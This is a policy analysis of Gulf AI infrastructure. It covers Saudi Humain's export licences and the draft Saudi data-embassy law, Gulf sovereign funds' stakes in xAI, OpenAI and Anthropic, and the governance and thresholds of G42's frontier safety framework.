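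The expansion with Nvidia in October 2026 was more modest. Humain plans to install GB300-generation chips first and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The new chips and the 18,000 promised in 2025 total 45,000, more than the licence allows. Vera Rubin chips would also use up the allowance faster, because they are much more powerful than GB300s and the department counts in GB300-equivalents. Humain will probably need another licence in 2027 if it goes ahead with both orders.

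Commerce does not appear to have announced another licence for Humain by early December 2026, and there is no public count of the chips that have arrived under the first. The AMD chips must also have had American permission, because they are far above the control threshold. Either they count towards the 35,000 or BIS approved them without an announcement, in which case Humain could have permission for more chips than is publicly known.

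### Why Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia remains in country group D:4, which the UAE left in July. In November 2026 BIS restored the earlier licence requirement for that group when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The requirement applies to any advanced chip sent to the kingdom, even if an American company will own it. Amazon can therefore bring GB300s to Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one for Riyadh.

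BIS could remove the licence requirement for Humain by moving Saudi Arabia to Country Group A:5. It could then exempt almost every company in the kingdom or, as in the UAE, only recipients on an approved list.

Some of the reasons BIS gave for favouring the UAE also apply to Saudi Arabia. Saudi investment commitments in the United States are close to $1 trillion, according to Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*, and the two countries signed a defence agreement in November 2025. BIS also cited the UAE's part in the war with Iran and the export control officer posted there. These may explain some of the difference in treatment. Politics could explain the rest, in which case Saudi Arabia's position could change quickly.

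Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". G42 has been looking for an American majority owner, but Humain has sold nearly half its shares to another Saudi state company. A New York listing would help only if American investors bought enough shares to influence the company.

Licensing delays Humain, but it gives BIS more power over Humain than over G42. If Humain breaks its reporting conditions, BIS can refuse the next shipment. G42 can import chips until April without a new application or new conditions. Saudi Arabia, the less trusted of the two countries, is therefore under closer American supervision than the UAE, at least on paper. The November rule on remote access applies to both companies, so Humain would need a separate licence to rent a large number of chips to Chinese companies.

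### Who would train models in the kingdom

Elon Musk's xAI is the company most likely to train a frontier model in Saudi Arabia. It was to be the first customer of the 500-megawatt data centre. If filled with GB300s, the site would have the computing power of about 640,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 45 days. But xAI could also use the site to run its chatbot, Grok, and the announcement did not commit it to training there. If it did, it would presumably keep the weights, and Humain would earn rent.

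An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's Nvidia expansion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the customer is a frontier laboratory, it might train models there, whereas a bank or an oil company would probably only run them.

That leaves 34 megawatts for other customers and for Humain itself, enough to power roughly 11,000 chips. Even if they were all GB300s, they would have more than eight times the computing speed of the cluster that MBZUAI appears to have used for K2-V2. They could repeat the main training run of K2 Horizon's flagship in under three days. Humain would then have enough compute to train a good model of its own, so a lack of experienced researchers is likely to hold it back more than a lack of chips.

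### Humain's own models

Humain's main model is ALLaM, which works mostly in Arabic and English. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, started the series before Humain existed and built some early versions by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Arabic text, as the developers of Jais did in Abu Dhabi. Humain now offers ALLaM to the public through a chatbot, Humain Chat. It also sells computers under the name Horizon and a product for businesses called Humain One, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

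Humain's owners call ALLaM one of the world's most powerful multimodal (able to handle more than text) Arabic models, but their press release gives no test scores to support the claim. Even if it is true, leading in Arabic falls far short of leading in general ability, because few developers compete in Arabic and the largest American models also work well in it.

Humain has not publicly shown that it can train a large model from scratch that competes with the best open models. MBZUAI has done so, and published its data, code and failures for others to check. Humain could still hire a capable team or license a foreign model and adapt it, which may be the better business decision for a company that mainly sells computing power and services.

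### Foreign law inside Saudi data centres

In April 2025 the Saudi telecommunications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment until 14 May. The law would allow "data embassies", which are data centres in one country where another country's law applies. The idea comes from a 2017 agreement under which Estonia keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Saudi Arabia wants to use it to attract investment in data centres on a much larger scale.

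The draft AI law has three kinds of hub, which the law firms Al Tamimi and CMS summarise in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) and *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) respectively.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A foreign government, for its own use | A company that has an agreement with a foreign government | A Saudi-registered company with official approval |
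| Agreement needed | Between the two governments | Between Saudi Arabia, the foreign government and the operator | Between the company and the Saudi authority |
| Law that applies | The foreign government's | The foreign government's | For customer data, that of the customer's home country |
| Immunity for staff | Similar to diplomats' | Unclear | None |

Suppose a German hospital stored records with a Saudi cloud company that ran a virtual hub for German customers. A German court could order the company to hand over or delete the records, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order. Saudi police who wanted the records would presumably have to ask Germany. Such an arrangement would benefit foreign users of a chatbot hosted in the kingdom, whose conversations might otherwise be open to Saudi investigators.

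The protection has large exceptions. Saudi authorities could enter a private hub in an emergency and intervene in a virtual hub if they thought an activity threatened the national interest. The Council of Ministers could end an agreement on national security grounds or after a break in diplomatic relations. Users of a virtual hub might then have 120 days to leave. Saudi Arabia would decide when its security was at stake, so the law would protect customers best while relations were good.

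The draft also has much less to do with AI than its title suggests. O'Connell notes in *Public consultation on Draft “AI Hub” Law* that "AI" appears only in the title, while the text refers to "advanced technologies". The summaries list rules on data, operators, immunity and termination, but no duty to test models, report training runs or protect model weights. A hub would be subject only to the foreign country's safety rules. If that country were the United States, American courts could deal with a theft of weights or a dispute over data, but few American laws would regulate how safely the operator trains its models.

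Saudi rules would largely not apply to an embassy-style hub. In July 2026 SDAIA published a national framework for managing AI risks, a guide for public and private bodies, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The hub could probably ignore it. That would make little difference at present, because the framework is guidance, but the exemption would matter more if Saudi Arabia later made such rules binding.

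American export controls would still apply, since they cover the chips wherever they are, but a hub could make compliance harder to check. If India ran a private hub on Saudi soil, an American inspector would probably need permission from both governments to count the chips inside. The draft's categories would also cover a Chinese hub if Riyadh and Beijing agreed on one. That hub could not lawfully receive advanced American chips without a licence, but it could use Chinese ones.

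Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft when the law firm CMS reviewed the country's rules in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and there was no sign that it had done so by early December 2026. Humain's agreements therefore rest on ordinary Saudi law, the contracts and any conditions BIS has attached. A company planning a frontier training run in the kingdom cannot yet rely on foreign jurisdiction to protect its weights.

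### Commitments on Chinese suppliers

Saudi Arabia and the United States signed an AI memorandum during the crown prince's visit to Washington on 18 November 2025. It would give the kingdom American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) described an assurance that adversaries would not use the systems. Neither description names a Chinese company or explains how anyone would check compliance.

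The next day the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their joint statement, *The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025), covers advanced chip supply, new data centres and investment, but contains no safeguards for the chips. Any firm promise about Chinese equipment is more likely to be in the licence conditions that Commerce announced that day but has not published.

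G42's promises about Huawei hardware and shares in Chinese companies were specific enough for reporters to check. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a general promise to keep out "foreign influence".

Humain's known hardware partners are American, among them Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Qualcomm and Groq, and because the company was founded in 2025, it has little old equipment to replace. But Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba's cloud business operates in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with local partners. Humain is also taking over computing assets from Aramco, and its owners have not said who made that equipment. Washington therefore has reason to ask whether Humain's network contains Chinese hardware and whether Chinese customers use its chips. BIS can ask both questions when it reviews each licence application.

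### A later start than Abu Dhabi's

G42 was seven years old when the PIF launched Humain, and Abu Dhabi developers had already released the Falcon and Jais models. Saudi Arabia had a strong research university in KAUST, but it did not build a laboratory there to compete with MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. The institute's researchers have trained a large model and need more chips. Humain has a licence for far more chips than the institute is known to have used, but it has only been training models for a short time.

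Abu Dhabi has tried to make one company, G42, trustworthy enough to import chips freely, first through its agreement with Microsoft and now perhaps through American ownership. Saudi Arabia still applies for licences, and its draft law would offer foreign governments legal authority inside the data centres rather than shares in a company. Any frontier model developed in the kingdom in the next few years will most likely belong to an American tenant such as xAI.

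## Gulf sovereign funds as shareholders in American AI laboratories

Humain, which plans to host xAI's chips in Saudi Arabia, is also an xAI shareholder. It announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in the company's latest funding round. Qatar's sovereign fund owns shares in xAI and Anthropic. Abu Dhabi's MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has invested in xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

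### Who has invested in what

MGX took part in four very large funding rounds in the first five months of 2026 and co-led two of them, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, counts the March round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined three successive Anthropic rounds, according to Zawya.

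| Investor | Laboratory | Known purchases | Sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Several rounds from 2024; co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026 | Not published |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026; joined the $65 billion round in May; bought more at the stock-market listing in November | Not published |
| MGX | xAI | Rounds in 2024 and 2026, including the $20 billion round of January 2026 | Not published |
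| Mubadala | Anthropic | Bought shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024 | About $500 million |
| QIA | Anthropic | $13 billion round of September 2025, then the February and May rounds | Not published |
| QIA | xAI | Rounds in 2024 and 2026 | Not published |
| Humain | xAI | The $20 billion round | $3 billion |

Another Saudi investor, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding, bought xAI shares in 2024. The PIF owns about 17% of Kingdom Holding. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, so these investors now hold SpaceX shares. No Saudi state investor is publicly known to have bought shares directly in OpenAI or Anthropic.

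### How much of the money came from the Gulf

The laboratories publish the size of each funding round but rarely what each investor paid, so outsiders can only set limits on the Gulf's total contribution or estimate it roughly.

Humain supplied $3 billion, or 15%, of xAI's $20 billion round, and MGX and QIA also invested. Of all the laboratories, xAI has the largest known Gulf share in a single round. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised by March. MGX and many other investors supplied the remaining $12 billion, so MGX's share was less than a tenth of the total.

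MGX's investment in Anthropic is harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in a round that later grew to $30 billion. On 19 November, Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, and MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion.

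These two figures are inconsistent if MGX bought most of its stake in February. Anthropic would have to be worth almost $9 trillion now for even a $900 million investment at February's $380 billion valuation to have gained $20 billion. Either MGX invested far more than Bloomberg's sources expected, or most of the gain comes from shares it acquired earlier. The shares Mubadala bought from FTX are an obvious candidate, because Mubadala is one of MGX's founding partners, but neither has said publicly whether those shares moved to MGX. EnterpriseAM described QIA as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February, which overlooks Mubadala's purchase.

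MGX's unrealized gain of $20 billion from Anthropic's IPO means that it held at least 206 million shares. If Anthropic was worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion that day, MGX owned at least 1% to 2% of it. This would make MGX one of the largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic partners, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 界面.

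The value of a stake overstates how much its owner invested. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to list its shares. If MGX and QIA had together supplied as much as $10 billion, that would be about 7% of the total. Some of MGX's money isn't from Abu Dhabi, because its $49 billion fund includes commitments from outside investors.

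### What the shares give their owners

A share gives a claim on a company's value and may also carry votes. Investors in a private company can negotiate for more, such as a board seat, the right to send an observer to board meetings, regular financial information, or the right to buy into later funding rounds. None of the three laboratories appears to have announced a board seat for a Gulf fund, and the funds' contracts are not public.

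Anthropic's public voting rules leave outside shareholders with little power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
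| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote a share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Only Class A shares were for sale in the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The shares MGX bought in November therefore carry votes. But Class A holders share 49.9% of the general votes, so a fund with 2% of the Class A shares would have about 1% of the votes. It could not elect a director against the founders' wishes, and it has no say over the majority of directors, whom the trust appoints. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, which gives outside shareholders no extra power.

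OpenAI and SpaceX keep control away from their investors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX.

Information may be more useful to MGX than votes, since it owns shares in three competitors and could compare their finances and plans. Sam Altman said in a filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that investors with access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in a rival. If OpenAI applied that rule to MGX, MGX had to remain a passive investor in Anthropic and xAI or lose its access. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, American securities law generally bars them from giving important news to favoured shareholders first.

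### How the United States reviews these investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase or undo one after it has closed. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller investments in companies that work with critical technology or critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. The laboratories probably fall into this group, if only because their chatbots collect personal data from millions of users.

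A small stake comes under this wider power only if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology. There is no minimum size, so a fund with 0.5% and an observer seat could face a review that a fund with 5% and no special rights would avoid. A state-owned fund must also notify the committee before acquiring 25% or more of the votes in such a company, but no Gulf fund is near that level.

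American law rewards Gulf funds for staying passive. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review for investors from allied countries that keep their distance from adversaries such as China, and he welcomed passive investment from everywhere. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States works confidentially, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has examined any of the Gulf stakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security has promised to favour MGX's chip applications, but this gives the fund no rights in an American company.

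CFIUS bases its definition of critical technology largely on the export control lists. When BIS removed model weights from those lists in November 2026, the committee probably lost one of its reasons for treating a closed model as critical technology.

### The reasoning in Amodei's memo

Anthropic was the last of the three to seek Gulf money, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given reasons for caution. In an October 2024 essay, he argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Earlier that year, when FTX's stake in Anthropic was for sale, the company had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds but did not stop Mubadala from buying some of the shares.

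In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei accepted that this would enrich dictators and called a rule against any bad person ever benefiting from the company's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

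Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. Anthropic's competitors were already taking Gulf investment, so he argued that if Anthropic alone refused, it would fall behind without keeping Gulf governments out of the industry. He would have preferred that all the companies refuse, but they had never agreed to.

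The message then distinguished financial investment from control of computing capacity. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because a government that holds them could use AI for military dominance or to pressure democracies. A shareholder with no other rights gets only a financial return. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei therefore wanted the investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial".

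Amodei also doubted that this limit would hold. He thought investors who might join the next round have "some soft power" even without formal rights, and he worried that Anthropic could not raise the largest sums without agreeing to some of the other things the funds might want.

### The objections

Critics called the change hypocritical. That charge depends on whether a passive shareholder helps set the terms of AI development. If it does not, taking the money is compatible with the 2024 essay, but not with refusing to enrich autocrats. The memo conceded this, and MGX's large gain has since made the concession more significant. The gain belongs largely to a government that jails its critics, and Anthropic cannot control how Abu Dhabi spends it.

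The claim that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker now than it did in July 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were offered. The listing and a simultaneous private share sale raised more than $107 billion. Anthropic could probably have replaced the Gulf's contribution, but Amodei could not have known that sixteen months earlier, when the company was worth less than a tenth as much.

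In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper concentrated on China and did not mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of Anthropic. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) objects mainly to this omission. It accepts that the stake is probably small and its influence limited. Anthropic declined to comment. The company could reasonably answer that China builds rival models and the UAE is an American partner. But its earlier case against Gulf clusters was about authoritarian governments in general, so readers of the policy paper had good reason to want to know about the shareholding.

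### What Anthropic did next

Six weeks after the memo leaked, Anthropic named QIA among the significant investors in its $13 billion round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the company had previously ignored. MGX and QIA both joined the next two rounds, and MGX bought more shares at the listing.

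Anthropic seems to have kept to the limit in the memo so far. It has announced no board seat for a Gulf fund, no Saudi state investor and no data centre of its own in the Gulf. MGX's public statement on the May round praised Anthropic's spending on safety research and on interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers (The National, 2026).

### Whether influence has followed the money

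Humain provides the clearest evidence that Gulf investors want something besides a return, since it intends to use its planned venture fund to bring customers to its data centres. It may have had the same aim when it invested $3 billion in xAI, three months after the two companies announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI as the future tenant. The companies may nonetheless have negotiated the two deals together.

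OpenAI's dealings with Abu Dhabi followed the opposite order. MGX invested in 2024 and joined the American Stargate project in January 2025, and OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi cluster four months later. This is consistent with Abu Dhabi buying influence over where OpenAI builds, but cheap energy and White House support would also explain the choice. OpenAI had still not signed the lease in mid-September 2026, even though MGX had just co-led OpenAI's largest funding round. If MGX had much power over OpenAI's decisions, it would presumably have used that power to fill a building that G42 had nearly finished.

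In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which tested its investors' influence. *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic 2026) reports that Fortune spoke to six people who had invested in the company. One disagreed with its position, another urged realism about America's adversaries and a third said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had done the right thing. Investors could lobby Amodei privately, but they were too divided to press for the same outcome. No Gulf fund spoke publicly, and there is no known case of one asking Anthropic to change a policy.

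Private influence would leave little trace, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence against it. Such influence would probably appear first at a laboratory that needed another large investment. Anthropic is now less exposed to this pressure than Amodei feared, because it can sell shares on the open market, although Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI is more exposed. In October it was seeking $30 billion from investors including MGX and BlackRock, the American asset manager, at a valuation it had set itself, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). Abu Dhabi could ask for a signed lease as part of that deal.

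The shares give Abu Dhabi another reason not to misuse its position as host, because MGX's investment would lose value if G42 stole OpenAI's weights or cut the power.

### Where the money goes

The laboratories spend most of what they raise on computing capacity and staff, largely in the United States. A fund that owns 2% of Anthropic does not get model weights, training methods or chips. Its purchase strengthens an American company but does not help Abu Dhabi's own developers. The benefit to the company may also be small if another investor would have bought the same shares.

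The returns could have a larger effect than the original investments. MGX's $20 billion gain would pay for more than half of the full Stargate UAE cluster, by Epoch AI's cost estimate. But MGX would have to sell shares first. It also aims to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, according to *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) on UAE Perspectives, a site that promotes the Emirati view.

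MGX's money may do more in France than in the United States to change who can build frontier models. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the developer Mistral plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, and Mistral will have priority in using it. Mistral has far less compute than the American laboratories and, unlike them, might struggle to find another investor to pay for a site of that size.

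## G42's safety framework and the rules that bind AI developers in the Gulf

Two Abu Dhabi bodies, G42 and TII, were among sixteen AI developers that made a joint set of safety promises in May 2024. Mistral, the French developer that MGX is helping to supply with compute, was another. G42 later published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the model capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do if they appear. The framework is voluntary, and G42 can drop it at any time. Binding duties for frontier developers in the Gulf come mostly from American and European rules that apply to companies or products across borders.

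### The promises made at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds above which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

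The commitments carry no penalty, and they rely on governments in a way that works better in London than in Abu Dhabi. Signatories are supposed to consult their "home governments" about their thresholds and share details with them that are too sensitive to publish. But the Abu Dhabi government owns TII, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so either body would largely be reporting problems to the people who already run it.

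The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Neither G42 nor TII is known to have trained such a model, so neither has had to assess one. But both companies also promised to publish a framework by a fixed deadline, and TII missed it.

When the UK government announced the signatories, it drew attention to TII and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. In December 2025 both were among six companies without a safety framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Two others, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of other kinds. Four more companies had signed by then, so eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same count. It is unclear whether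 TII has published a framework since.

G42 and the American start-up Magic both published safety frameworks when they were far from the frontier, with stricter tests that begin only as their models improve. TII could do the same, even though its recent Falcon models are small. It also releases its models' weights, so it has to decide before each release what would be too dangerous to publish.

### G42's thresholds and safeguards

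G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. G42 (2025) says that METR and SaferAI, a French research group, helped draft it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it at length alongside eleven other frameworks.

The framework has two thresholds, one biological and one cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only an introductory background in biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons that do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage, whether or not the targets are secured.

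G42 tests for these abilities in two stages. It first runs benchmarks, and if its model scores lower than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Otherwise it has to run deeper tests, in which its staff use further training and software tools to overcome the model's refusals and find out what it can really do.

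The presumption saves a small developer a lot of work, and it is reasonable while that developer is well behind the best models. But it depends on someone else having thoroughly tested a stronger model and found it safe. As those models improve, fewer will be safe enough to serve as the comparison, and G42 will have to do more of the testing itself.

G42 has described the scope of its framework inconsistently. Its press release and its transparency report eight months later both listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among the thresholds. But the framework's initial list includes only biological and cyber threats, and the summary on G42's website mentions autonomy as a possible future addition.

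Each threshold is tied to two sets of safeguards, one against misuse of a released model and one against theft of its weights.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | Nothing new; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; G42 filters prompts and monitors use | Theft is highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored group |
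| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse; G42 releases it in phases | Security withstands concerted attempts with state support; more than one person must approve access |
| 4 | The model resists concerted attempts with state support | Much the same as level 3 |

G42's initial thresholds appear to require level 2 safeguards, because the company promised to define more advanced thresholds, with safeguards such as those of level 3, once a model reaches an initial one. It has therefore not yet specified which abilities would require the strictest protection. Its descriptions of security at levels 3 and 4 are also almost identical, so it is unclear what level 4 would add.

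G42's framework requires the company to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the required safeguards against misuse, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the required security. Only eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had any conditions for halting development. G42's framework mentions open release only at level 1, which implies that the company would not openly release the weights of a model that crossed either threshold.

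The misuse safeguards apply to products that G42 deploys externally, and the security levels are meant to prevent theft, including by foreign spies. It is unclear whether either would restrain the Emirati state if it asked G42 for a model, or for a version that does not refuse requests.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it planned to be the first tenant of a G42 data centre. The table uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR was still quoting in December 2025.

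| | G42 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Initial biological threshold | Someone with introductory biology could develop a weapon, or the model could help design a worse one | A novice gets meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Higher biological threshold | Not yet defined | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do the whole job itself |
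| If safeguards fall short | Restrict deployment; pause development if the weights are not secure | No release above the "high" threshold; halt development at the "critical" one until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | A governance board reviews models; executives approve changes to the framework | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group |

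OpenAI measures against a fixed 2021 baseline, so its standard does not slip as dangerous help becomes easier to find elsewhere, whereas G42's presumption makes its standard depend on other developers' models. G42 also has a single biological threshold that includes the design of new weapons, which OpenAI puts in its higher category. If G42 applied its rule literally, a model with that capability would get only level 2 safeguards until G42 revised the framework.

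Authority over AI releases is more scattered at G42 than at OpenAI. At OpenAI, one identifiable person makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk and release the model, though the board of directors can reverse that decision. According to G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a frontier committee must review and approve the company's riskiest models before launch. Another committee may halt any AI project "in extreme cases", and a third group, the responsible-AI team, approves projects. A business leader can apply for a temporary exemption from G42's general responsible-AI policy. G42 has not explained which body would prevail if they disagreed.

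All four people G42 named to its original governance board worked for the company. One of them, Andrew Jackson, was its chief responsible AI officer and also the chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI products. He might therefore have had to judge a model his own staff had built. Another, general counsel Martin Edelman, is also a G42 director, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, so he helps supervise a safety process in which he takes part.

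Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake represent two American investors on G42's board. Smith is probably the outsider in the best position to object to a release, because Microsoft's agreement with G42 also covers responsible AI. But he is only one director, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the board.

### What G42 has published since

In May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* named Anthropic and G42 as companies that had already committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. G42's press release promised annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", but the framework itself commits the company only to an annual external review of whether the framework is adequate by industry standards. A reviewer could judge it adequate without checking whether G42's staff had tested a model.

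The October 2025 transparency report again promised annual audits. It said the following pages would give further details, but they add little beyond a general plan to incorporate external audits. The first annual review should have taken place by about February 2026. G42 appears not to have published a review or a second transparency report by early December, although it had said it would update the first report every year. It may have commissioned a review and kept the result private.

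The transparency report describes G42's procedures in detail. It states that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training in AI risks, that suppliers must answer a checklist of more than forty questions, and that an outside company runs an anonymous hotline. It also shows that some of the governance structure was not yet working. G42 had allowed six months to set it up, but after eight months its highest responsible-AI council had only its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage".

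The report gives no results for any model against either threshold and records no decision to release, restrict or pause one. Perhaps no G42 model has come close to a threshold, but G42 could have published that finding with the supporting scores. It had already built a tool for this, the X-Risks Leaderboard, launched alongside the framework to compare models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. When it describes G42's evaluation work, the report instead features a leaderboard for medical models and another for Arabic writing.

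In February 2026 G42 cited its own transparency report and "Responsible AI Compendium" as evidence that it puts its commitments into practice.

G42 seems not to have revised its framework since February 2025, as the download page mentioned no revision in May 2026. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its equivalent policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Revisions can also weaken a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which SaferAI scored twelve frameworks, found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification. An unrevised framework avoids that problem, but G42 wrote its only known version for the models of early 2025.

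SaferAI's scores were generally low. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The gap between the best and the typical developer was widest in governance, where G42's arrangements also look weakest.

### Which models the framework covers

G42 applies its responsible-AI rules to the models it builds and the ones it buys. It can also attach conditions to models it passes on to customers, such as requiring them to tell users they are talking to a machine. None of its published rules clearly extends to models that tenants train or run on its chips. If OpenAI trained a model in a G42 data centre, OpenAI's framework would apply.

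If MBZUAI rented the same chips, probably no safety framework would apply. The university did not sign the Seoul commitments and is not on METR's list of developers with frameworks. It trained K2 Horizon, probably the strongest model to come out of Abu Dhabi, and released it without testing how much it could help someone make a weapon. Abu Dhabi's one published framework belongs to G42, which is better known for owning chips than for training large models.

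The Jais models are a borderline case. Workers in a G42 training programme contributed 14 billion tokens of Arabic text to the series, and Inception42 helped adapt K2 Horizon into Jais 3. If Jais 3 counts as a G42 model, G42 should have compared it with the thresholds before release. G42 does not appear to have published such a comparison.

G42 could close much of the gap by using its rental contracts to require any customer that trains a very large model to have and follow a safety framework. The November export rule already requires G42 to identify its largest customers, so this would take little extra work. Turning away a state university that shares some of G42's leaders would be harder.

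### Binding law in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE has guided AI developers mainly through documents that carry no penalties. G42's transparency report lists several, including the 2022 ethics principles and a July 2024 charter on AI development. Binding laws have mostly covered data and the government's own use of AI. A 2021 federal law protects personal data but exempts government bodies. Since 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, has regulated autonomous systems that process personal data. Neither set of rules addresses the risk of terrorists misusing a model.

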